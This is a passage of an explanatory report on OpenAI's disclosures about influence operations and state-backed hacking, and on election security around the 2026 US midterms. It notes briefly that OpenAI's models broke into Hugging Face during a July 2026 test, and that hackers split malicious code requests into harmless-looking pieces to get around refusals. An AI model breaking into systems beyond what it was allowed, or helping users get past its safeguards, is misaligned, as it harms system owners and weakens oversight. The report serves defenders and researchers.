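| 5 | A celebrity or politician responds to it or repeats it | A Russian hoax in Peru, October 2026 |
| 6 | A policy change or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

The scale measures how far a message travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that the effect on people's minds remains an open question. Follower numbers can also mislead. OpenAI warned that the Focus Lens News account, which had 17,000 followers on X, looked like an old account that somebody had taken over.

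### The reports of 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five influence operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI said the operators used its models to write and translate comments, correct grammar, debug simple code, and invent names and biographies for fake accounts. The Israeli operation, run by a political marketing firm called Stoic, mostly posted about the war in Gaza. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Stoic's fake accounts posed as Jewish students and African Americans, among others. The firm also tried to influence India's election by criticising the governing party and praising the opposition.

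GZERO Media's *Generative influence* called the operations simplistic and ineffective. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against relying too heavily on the report, because nobody knew which operations remained undiscovered. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council thought it was good that OpenAI was acting, but found it "amusing" that the company worried about election misuse while rapidly releasing the technology that made it possible.

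The next election report came out on 9 October 2024, less than four weeks before the US presidential election. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. Not all of them were attempts to influence elections, although Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI* described them that way. Those that were involved elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. In the main American example, an Iranian operation generated long articles and comments about the presidential race.

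Nimmo told reporters that the operators were still experimenting and that AI had not brought them meaningfully larger audiences. The case that spread most widely was a hoax, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes*. It was a post that seemed to show a Russian troll whose ChatGPT subscription had run out, but OpenAI's models had not written it.

### From the German election to African newspapers

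OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, including scams, hacking and influence operations. In one, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025), accounts that appeared to originate in Russia wrote posts in German about Germany's 2025 election and criticised the United States and NATO. Germany had voted in February, so the published findings could help only with later elections.

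In October 2025, OpenAI described a potentially Chinese network that wrote mainly about the South China Sea and Hong Kong but also about US politics (OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”*, 2025). It also found that a Russian operation from its 2024 report had come back, this time using other companies' tools to make videos (OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025).

None of the influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, focused on a US election, but one illustrates how an account's following can affect the reach of propaganda. A Russian operator asked ChatGPT for a batch of posts about Ukraine. One post got 155,000 views on an account with 800,000 followers, while another from the same model and prompt got 57 views on an account with 800 followers.

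Another operator, probably Russian, published articles in African news outlets under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. His Facebook pages had little effect, but newspapers published his work, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 4.

In the same report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

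### The June 2026 report on data centres and tariffs

On 10 June, two weeks after its election plan, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its most detailed report of the year on American politics. The report described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. The accounts wrote about electricity prices, technology and tariffs, and neither group campaigned for or against a candidate in the midterms.

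OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They hid their location with VPNs and wrote prompts in Chinese, asking for short English comments and images arguing that AI data centres were driving up families' electricity bills. One request was for a comic strip about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power suppliers are paid to be available at peak demand. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X beside links to real news stories.

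The same group targeted Chinese people living abroad. ChatGPT refused its requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and tried to persuade a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to criticise American policy. They used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins and to edit their work reports. One of these reports advised giving fake Facebook accounts believable daily lives, keeping spare accounts, and testing which topics and advertisements worked best.

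The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and political cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes one in which Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled "Global Future". The group also wrote in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and some of its posts repeated antisemitic claims. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The wording of the prompts resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where the operators worked.

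OpenAI connected the tariff group to a set of X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI said these claims were entirely false. The accounts repeatedly interacted with the tariff group's accounts and amplified them. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Zhang said that some posts had about three views, and he suspected the views were his own, Nimmo's and the operator's. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1 but gave the data centre campaign no separate rating. Nimmo said the data centre group used both X and Facebook, which would fit Category 2 better.

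### The reports between July and the midterms

OpenAI published two more reports on influence operations before the vote, on 25 August and 8 October. Neither concerned an attempt to influence the midterms, although both included material about American politics.

The August report was about the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting it, mostly in English, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website featured a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

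One user also made a logo for "American Observer", a Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet. The channel promised, in clumsy English, "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operation's Telegram channels, aimed at several countries, generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

The institute told The Jerusalem Post that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and credits its sources in full. But its website credited an article on migration to a professor of food chemistry. A former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI acknowledged that real people in Israel may have represented the institute, and could not determine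 their connection to the users in Russia.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published 26 days before the midterms, described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that mainly covered the war between the United States and Iran and, to a lesser degree, American politics. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought a commercial firm might have run the Iranian operation for a client.

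Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted that the Russian operation was the first OpenAI had placed in Category 5. Its operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report on one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

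The operators mostly used ChatGPT to report their successes to a superior, and they took credit for some events they had not caused, so OpenAI could not rely on their accounts alone. In the Peruvian case, a local outlet had reported that one such school event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. He thought the Iranians had gained more, because AI helped them write articles that legitimate outlets would publish, which he said they would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

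### How much the reports prove

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. Operators can use another company's model, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. DiResta, citing a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, wrote that Iranian state propagandists also used that company's Claude. Nimmo described OpenAI's findings as coming from "our little slice of the AI world".

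OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. By June 2026 it had counted 61 misuse operations since early 2024, including scams. Outsiders cannot tell how many it missed or chose not to describe, so they cannot use the number to judge whether foreign interference is growing. Nimmo argued that knowing what OpenAI sees also reveals what it does not see, but that would be true only if the company caught most operations and published a fair selection of them. The lack of a report on the midterms is therefore weak evidence that nobody used ChatGPT to interfere in them.

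Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's other findings. Journalists found the Iranian articles and asked the outlets about them, and the Council on Foreign Relations could ask its own experts about the Burke Institute. But only OpenAI can see the prompts, and its conclusions about who ran an operation often depend on them.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest in the June report. The company needs data centres to train and run its models, and it benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with China. It was also the target of the false claims about stolen data. ChatGPT had not written those posts, so OpenAI had no prompts to study and relied on the X accounts' public activity. Reposts and similar timing make a connection plausible, but they are weaker evidence than OpenAI had for the rest of the report.

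The findings also suited people who already blamed foreigners for opposition to data centres. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that negative feeling about them was not "organic", according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that the report would fuel such claims from Republicans and supporters of AI.

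OpenAI's investigators tried to prevent that reading. Nimmo told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that the Chinese operation had tried to interfere in it. Zhang said that OpenAI was not attributing all criticism of data centres to foreigners. Their colleague Chris Nicholson, who works in global affairs and hosted the June event, was less careful and suggested that foreign influence was leading Americans to "oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures".

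The report's main finding, that the campaign had almost no audience, counts in OpenAI's favour because a company that only wanted to discredit its critics would have had little reason to admit it. Linvill also called China's use of AI in such work "interesting but not effective", according to The Executive Brief. He doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the data centre debate. OpenAI called the choice of its models ironic and could not explain it.

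### What an election office can do with them

An election office can use these reports to prepare for false claims. The Peruvian hoax began with a fake email from a public authority, and someone could similarly send polling places or local reporters a false notice in a county clerk's name. The office can tell them in advance which number to call to check a notice and where it publishes real ones. It can also prepare for a false claim that hackers have stolen its voter list, like the claims about ChatGPT data.

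The reports may also help officials decide whether to respond to a false claim. A public denial from the secretary of state would draw far more attention to a false post with three views than its author could. But a false story in a local newspaper needs a quick answer, even if a fake journalist wrote it.

OpenAI's reports are less useful as an early warning. The fake journalists' first known article appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI publicly described the operation. In late October, OpenAI also set up a "war room" to watch for misuse during the midterms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*), but it too could detect only activity involving OpenAI's own products.

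A report on fake accounts cannot protect a server. Banning a propagandist from OpenAI's services does not fix the flaws in a county's website or remove posts already on social media. OpenAI's reports on hacking groups are closer to what a security team needs. If someone claims to have stolen a county's voter list, the county still has to examine its own systems to find out whether the claim is true.

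## What the reports show about state-backed hacking, and what is shared with defenders

State-backed hackers have mostly used ChatGPT for routine work. In the cases OpenAI has published, they asked it to look things up, translate, fix code and write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. OpenAI closed the accounts and generally concluded that its models had given the hackers little they could not get elsewhere. No published case has surfaced of a state-backed group using ChatGPT to hack an election office, a voting system manufacturer or a political campaign.

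### The first five groups

OpenAI published its first hacking cases on 14 February 2024, after working with Microsoft's threat intelligence team. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups linked to four countries. The group names come from Microsoft, which names each country's groups after a different kind of weather.

| Group | Linked to | What it used OpenAI's models for |
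|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, debugging code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, help with code, researching how to hide a program on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with app and web code, probable phishing text, researching how malware avoids detection |
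| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, reading about known vulnerabilities, simple scripts, possible phishing text |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar, help with scripts |

OpenAI terminated the accounts. It said the activity was consistent with earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 had offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools could do without AI. SecureWorld (2024) reported that both companies still regarded such groups' use of AI as a growing threat.

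### Iranian and Chinese groups in the October 2024 report

OpenAI's next hacking cases included an attack on its own staff. In May 2024 an outside source warned the company that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users with a problem and attached a file that would have given them control of the computer. OpenAI's security systems had already blocked the emails.

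Investigators then examined the servers behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts that also used them. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the users asked about known vulnerabilities and how to find software that still had them. They also asked which subjects would interest government employees and what to name an attachment to get it past filters. Answers to those last two questions would be just as useful to someone targeting a county clerk, whose staff open attachments from strangers every day. OpenAI banned the accounts and said its models had apparently given the group no new abilities.

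An Iranian group, STORM-0817, asked for help with Android spyware that could collect contacts, call records, files and the phone's location. OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) described the spyware as fairly basic and unfinished. The group also worked on a tool for collecting Instagram profiles, which it seems to have tested on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. Because the hackers asked for help while they were still building the spyware, OpenAI learned about their server before the operation was fully running. OpenAI disabled the group's accounts and gave other companies technical traces of the group, known as indicators.

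Another Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, used ChatGPT to help plan attacks on industrial control systems, according to *Iran and China-linked actors used ChatGPT for preparing attacks* (Paganini, 2024). The group has links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had previously targeted water utilities in the United States and Ireland without advanced techniques. Its choice of victims should worry election offices because they have similar weaknesses.

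### The cases of 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it thought might belong to North Korean hackers. The users had researched phishing, malware, tools for breaking into computers and ways to target cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) said that some of the activity was consistent with Kimsuky, a group also known as Emerald Sleet, whose accounts OpenAI had closed a year earlier. If the match is right, the group returned after the first ban.

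In June, OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts that used servers and networks related to APT5 and APT15, two groups that others had publicly attributed to China. The account holders had used the models to research vulnerabilities, write scripts, translate and solve technical problems. The June report also covered a Russian-speaking malware developer, described in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), but speaking Russian is not evidence that the developer worked for the Russian government.

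The October 2025 report had the most detailed account of a group that probably works for a state. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Its members asked ChatGPT to write short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese that seemed to come from academics or conference organisers. They also used it to fix code for controlling infected computers. OpenAI considered them technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed details of encryption but then used a single fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures.

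A second set of accounts in that report worked in Korean on malware and phishing, often with cryptocurrency as the bait. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. The activity looked North Korean, but OpenAI could not confirm that independently and found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign. OpenAI disabled the accounts in both cases and shared indicators with partners. A third hacking case in the report involved Russian-speaking criminals.

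### Fewer hacking cases in 2026

The reports OpenAI published in February, June, August and October 2026 were about scams and covert operations to influence or approach people. None of them included a case of state-backed hacking.

The closest case to state-backed hacking in the reports is an operation that OpenAI described in February and named "Silver Lining Playbook". Users who were probably in China wrote emails offering paid consulting work to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails flattered the recipients, described the work vaguely and tried to move them quickly to a video call. One user also wanted software that swaps faces during live video. OpenAI thought this resembled the way foreign intelligence services recruit people. It could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and it did not mention any election officials among the intended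 recipients. An official who accepted such an offer could give away information even if all their software was patched.

State-backed hackers may still be using AI despite the lack of new cases. Google, which also investigates misuse of its models, described language models as essential to government-backed attackers for technical research and targeting.

### How much the models helped

OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products do not make hackers more dangerous. Its evidence is also incomplete, because investigators can read a request for code and the model's answer but usually can't see what the user did next. In October 2025, OpenAI said its models refused openly malicious requests, so hackers asked for pieces of code that looked harmless and probably put them together elsewhere. For example, code that reads saved browser passwords could be part of a password manager or a tool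 for stealing passwords.

The finding is still plausible for those cases, because a search engine, a textbook or a bilingual colleague could have provided most of what the hackers requested. But an election office's main concern is whether a model makes hackers more effective, even if it gives them no new ability. OpenAI thought the Chinese group had probably made fewer language mistakes and fixed its code faster with the model's help. Clerks often learn to recognise phishing by its clumsy English, and a model removes that clue.

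The 2024 finding is also out of date for newer models. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* reported that by December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every future model could reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level could automate an attack from start to finish, or find and exploit serious vulnerabilities by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's published evidence about state-backed hackers therefore mainly covers models much weaker than the ones it now offers to defenders.

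### Why the lack of election cases proves little

The published cases suggest that these groups used ChatGPT to pursue interests in defence, diplomacy, Taiwanese chips, dissidents and money, at least where OpenAI could tell. If many of them had asked about poll books or voting machine makers, OpenAI would probably have noticed, and would have had good reason to say so in an election year.

Often, though, OpenAI could not have known the target. A hacker can ask for help fixing a script without saying whose computer it will run on. A phishing email about an unpaid invoice could go to a bank or to a county election office. OpenAI might also leave a case out of its reports to protect a victim or a criminal investigation.

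Hackers can also attack an election without ChatGPT. Forest Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian military intelligence hackers better known as Fancy Bear. According to a 2018 US indictment, they broke into the Democratic Party's computers during the 2016 campaign, years before ChatGPT existed. When OpenAI found the group's accounts, the users were asking about satellites and radar, but those questions are very weak evidence of what the rest of the group was doing.

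### What OpenAI shares, and with whom

OpenAI's best-documented sharing is with other technology companies, and it goes in both directions. The 2024 disclosure came out of work with Microsoft. An outside tip started the investigation of SweetSpecter, and a lead from Meta started the one into the fake scholar Manuel Godsin.

In one case, a recipient's response is also public. OpenAI banned Iranian accounts used to write articles and comments about the US and British elections, and told other companies what it had found. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that Meta then confirmed that an Instagram account in the operation had an Iranian connection. The exchange combined OpenAI's information about who wrote the text with Meta's information about who ran the account. This was an influence operation, but sharing information about hackers would work the same way.

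In the hacking cases, OpenAI usually said only that it had shared indicators with "industry partners". It did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any company that election offices rely on. A firm that filters email for thousands of counties could use one indicator to protect all of them, and the counties might never learn that it came from OpenAI.

Less is public about what OpenAI shares with governments. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had given information about the Russian and Iranian influence operations to the relevant authorities, but it did not name those authorities. OpenAI's April briefings to federal and state agencies were about what its new security model could do. Such a briefing might persuade a state to update its systems sooner, but the state would not learn from it which web addresses to block.

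Much of what OpenAI has written about sharing consists of proposals. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), called for government and industry to exchange information faster about attackers, their servers and their methods. OpenAI wanted the government to lead a centre where AI companies and others could coordinate in real time, and AI developers to exchange indicators through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, or something similar. The plan did not show that any of these new channels existed.

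More than 120 organisations later signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an August open letter that supported sharing threat intelligence. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC. The list did not include any of the big voting system manufacturers or either national association of state election officials.

In its May plan and October update, OpenAI described no channel for sending indicators to election offices beyond public reports and briefings. In April it had said it wanted to use existing government channels, but those for elections were in poor condition. The EI-ISAC had lost its federal funding, and three weeks before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government and its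 state and industry partners was weakening. MS-ISAC, OpenAI's partner in the Daybreak pilot, might be an alternative, but the two did not announce a regular supply of indicators.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would warn an election office that hackers had asked about. SweetSpecter wanted help attacking a well-known car manufacturer, and OpenAI did not say in its account of the case whether it had alerted the company. If a hacker asked ChatGPT about a particular county's registration website, OpenAI might be the only outsider that knew. Promising to warn the county directly would take little effort and could matter more than a public report months later.

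### How an office could use one indicator

OpenAI's account of the STORM-0817 case, for example, published the domain of a server the group used while testing its spyware, stickhero[.]pro. An infected phone would have contacted that server to send the data it had collected.

An election office's IT employee could search the office's network records for that domain to see whether any device had looked it up. If a phone had, the employee could disconnect it, keep it as evidence, and find out who used it and what it contained. The employee could also block the domain so that a phone infected later could not reach the server through the office's network. OpenAI also published the internal names of two apps that carried the spyware, and an office that manages its staff's phones centrally could search for those too.

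MS-ISAC could do this for many offices at once by adding the domain to a shared list of blocked addresses and asking its members to report any matches. If one county found an infected phone, the centre could warn the others and pass any new traces to security companies. Election offices would benefit only if they or their local governments were paying members.

A match would be a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack, because someone might have looked up the domain after reading about the case, or a new owner might have bought it. Finding no match would not prove the office was safe either, because the group could switch to another domain, and a phone using a mobile network would leave no trace in the office's records.

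Indicators also lose value quickly. OpenAI received the tip about SweetSpecter in May 2024 and published the case in October, which would have given the hackers about five months to change their servers. Partners that received indicators privately may have had them much sooner. Public reports are still useful for searching old records, but an office needs the information within days or hours to stop an attack in progress.

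### Why OpenAI both bans attackers and equips defenders

Hackers banned from OpenAI's models can still use others. The Chinese group in the October 2025 report was already looking into automating phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that people behind two other operations, probably from China, appeared to have used or tried to use another American company's models.

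In April 2026, OpenAI argued for its defensive programme on the grounds that attackers were already using several models and accounts, and could do real harm without the most advanced models. Once a county repairs a flaw in its results website, no attacker can use that flaw, whichever model helped them look for it. Daybreak is meant to help with such repairs. It also makes up for a limit of OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges could not prevent all misuse without severely restricting defenders too.

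Bans are still worthwhile, partly because they require no work from election offices. They force hackers to open new accounts or learn a different tool, and the investigations can reveal attacks that are still being prepared, as with STORM-0817. But once OpenAI closes an account, it can no longer use that account to see what the hacker is planning. The company has not explained how it decides when to stop watching an account and close it.

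The two kinds of work would help each other more if OpenAI passed on what it learned from banned accounts. Defenders could have used SweetSpecter's questions about particular vulnerabilities to decide which updates to install first. An office with Daybreak access could also have a model search months of network records for a list of recent indicators. OpenAI has proposed using shared intelligence to direct defenders towards the most serious threats, but it has not announced such an arrangement for election offices.

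## The Election Operations Center and the November 2026 midterms

In the last week of the midterm campaign, OpenAI gathered staff in an "Election Operations Center", which the press called a war room. It was first reported on 28 October, six days before the vote. OpenAI planned to keep it running until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico and NBC News. The centre mainly watched OpenAI's own products. There were a few attacks on websites on election day, but as of early December there was no publicly known break-in to a system that registers voters or counts ballots.

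### What the centre watched

Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, told Politico that the centre was "bringing our teams together to respond quickly to emerging issues" and to enforce the company's policies. He did not name the teams in that statement, but judging by the tasks he described, they probably included people who investigate misuse and people who maintain the voting information in ChatGPT.

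Lawson told NBC News that the centre would help users find reliable information about when, where and how to vote. OpenAI relied on the Associated Press for the race calls ChatGPT used, and on Democracy Works, a nonprofit, for voting information. If ChatGPT gave the wrong poll closing time for a state, staff on duty could presumably correct it while people could still vote.

The centre's other task was to combat misuse, including deepfakes. When a user asked for a picture of long lines at a polling place, for example, ChatGPT was supposed to produce a cartoon instead of a realistic image. OpenAI applied this rule to images that showed election interference or might discourage people from voting, while allowing illustration and social commentary. A cartoon is hard to pass off as a news photograph, but someone who wanted to deceive voters could use another company's image generator.

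OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Parks reported that the effort focused partly on preventing them from acting in a rogue way. OpenAI has not said whether the centre monitored the sessions of Daybreak users.

Social media companies ran war rooms in earlier elections, and *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) described the idea as an old playbook brought back for the age of deepfakes. A war room suits an AI company less well than a social network, which can see a false post spreading and take it down. OpenAI can see someone ask for the post, but once that person copies it elsewhere, the company has to search for it like anyone else.

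### Whether it had a line to election officials

No description has surfaced of a line of communication between the centre and state officials, CISA, voting system manufacturers or other AI companies. Lawson said OpenAI had put considerable effort into supporting "election defenders", but he was talking about the company's election work as a whole. The centre may have had private contacts, because OpenAI was already dealing with NASS and NASED, and its investigators had exchanged leads with other companies for years.

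A line to OpenAI would have let officials pass on leads as well as receive warnings. An official who received a fake notice could have sent OpenAI the wording, and its staff might have been able to check whether a ChatGPT user had produced it.

陈 (2026) reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, written for the Chinese news outlet The Paper, that Anthropic also opened a war room to watch for misuse of its platform, and that neither company had set one up before. No direct line from Anthropic's war room to election offices has been reported either.

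### Attacks on election-related websites

The most disruptive attack in the final days hit the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Its electronic filing system, which plays no part in voting, went offline at about 10 p.m. Eastern time on 26 October. The commission had shut down its web-facing services because hackers had targeted it, according to an email that Reuters obtained and Silverman (2026) described in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt*.

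The system was still down the next day. Political groups could not electronically file the reports on late spending due within 24 or 48 hours, although the public could still search older reports. The commission did not say who was responsible or whether anyone had broken into the system. The commission does not run polling places or count ballots, so the outage could not change votes, but it could keep voters from learning who was paying for late advertisements.

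A surge of traffic temporarily took down Washington State's online map of ballot drop boxes. The map was working again by the time Secretary of State Steve Hobbs spoke to a local television station on election day and called the incident a cyberattack (KIRO 7, *WA midterm election 2026*, 2026). Hobbs said 72 percent of voters were using drop boxes, so losing the map could have inconvenienced many people, though it would not have affected ballots already in the boxes.

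In a traffic flood, the attacker sends more requests than the server can answer. This does not require a flaw in the website's code, so Codex Security would have had little to find. The usual defence is a hosting service that filters out junk traffic or has enough capacity to absorb it. Staff with Daybreak access might have used a model to check the site's settings or review its logs afterwards, but there is no public sign that Washington's staff did.

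Another election office reported that hackers had tried and failed to get into its online services (DiMolfetta, 2026). DiMolfetta also reported that a state office had seen five spikes in traffic to its drop box locator on election day. The office may have been Washington's, and some of the traffic may have come from voters, since many people look for a drop box on the last day they can use one. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

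Nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of these incidents, or that OpenAI or its tools helped to cause, detect or stop them. The failed break-in attempts are the most relevant to Daybreak, because an attempt can fail when someone has already fixed the flaw it targets. But attackers routinely try old flaws on many websites, and most of those attempts fail without help from AI.

### Faulty scanners and false texts

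The election-day problem that drew the most suspicion was a scanner failure in Westchester County, New York, not an attack. Scanners across the county rejected paper ballots when the polls opened, because of what the Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) called a programming glitch. Voters put their completed ballots in bags for officials to process later. A judge allowed the county to move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse, which delayed the count until at least the next day.

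People on social media quickly called it cheating by Democrats. One post suggested that someone had arranged the fault to stop voting on election day, when more Republicans typically vote. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake, told reporters there were "no shenanigans". Suspicious Republicans probably trusted his word more than they would have trusted a statement from the county, since he had the most to lose if they were right.

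There is no evidence that AI caused the fault or that OpenAI's tools helped find it. Whether Codex Security could have caught it beforehand depends on where the error was. If it was in the ballot files prepared for this election, the manufacturer could have scanned its source code without finding it. The usual pre-election run of test ballots would have been a better check, provided it used the same files and settings as election day.

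Some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported receiving texts about polling place changes. The county had not sent them, and election watchdogs could not say who had or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. Writing such a text does not require AI, and no evidence has surfaced that the sender used any. OpenAI's work on securing software would not have stopped the messages, because the sender needed only phone numbers.

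Equipment problems in Florida also led to unfounded claims of Democratic interference, and a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported that floods and storms closed a handful of polling places, and that administrative mistakes disrupted voting in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas. None of these problems has any known connection to AI or OpenAI.

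In 2024, CISA updated reporters every few hours on problems around the country. In a passage quoted by Political Wire, the New York Times warned on the eve of the 2026 vote that the agency's absence would weaken federal help with everything from routine machine faults to online hoaxes. Westchester and Fulton County officials had to explain such problems to the public that day. By early December, no CISA statement or review covering these incidents had surfaced.

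### What OpenAI published afterwards

Two days after the vote, OpenAI released policies on data centres, as ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) reported, and announced its GPT-6 Cyber model. As of early December 2026, however, it had published no known report on what the Election Operations Center found, how many accounts the center closed, or what help the company gave election defenders.

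OpenAI had been more forthcoming after the 2024 election. It estimated that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden. The number has limited use, because many of those users may only have wanted a joke picture. Still, OpenAI evidently could count such requests and was willing to publish the result. Anthropic published a review of the 2026 midterms within a month, though part of it covered how often people had asked its chatbot about voting.

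OpenAI may still publish a report. It has often published cases months after the activity began, and an investigation that started in the last week of October could easily still be under way. A month without a report therefore doesn't show that the centre found nothing.

### Why a quiet election day proves little

Foreign hackers had mostly left voting systems alone in recent elections, even before OpenAI offered anyone special access. US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to anonymous sources who knew the classified findings (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. Public reviews of the 2020 and 2022 elections concluded that foreign actors had avoided hacking election infrastructure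 because it was technically difficult and they thought influence campaigns worked better.

The 2022 midterms, held three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, looked much like those of 2026. NCJA's *Digital interference didn't occur in midterm elections, experts say* reports that a flood of junk traffic made the Mississippi secretary of state's website unreachable for part of election day, but that experts saw no digital interference with the vote.

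A quiet election day, meaning one without a serious hack, would be only weak evidence that OpenAI's support worked, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose the chance of a serious hack that day was 5 percent without the support and 2.5 percent if the support worked. The chance of a quiet day would then be 95 percent if the support did nothing and 97.5 percent if it worked. After a quiet day, someone who began with even odds that the support worked should raise that probability to 50.6 percent. A quiet day would be stronger evidence if the starting risk were higher, but the record of recent elections gives little reason to assume that it is.

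There are also other explanations for the calm. Swenson (2026) reported in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that election officials had paid for private security services after the federal cuts. In 2026, people had mostly feared interference by the Trump administration, which had threatened to prosecute election officials and had not ruled out seizing voting machines. Fifield and Elkind (2026) found in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* that the day was mostly routine. Huseman (2026) considered in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* whether the courts, officials' preparations or the size of the Republican defeat explained the calm. OpenAI's tools could not have affected the courts or the margins.

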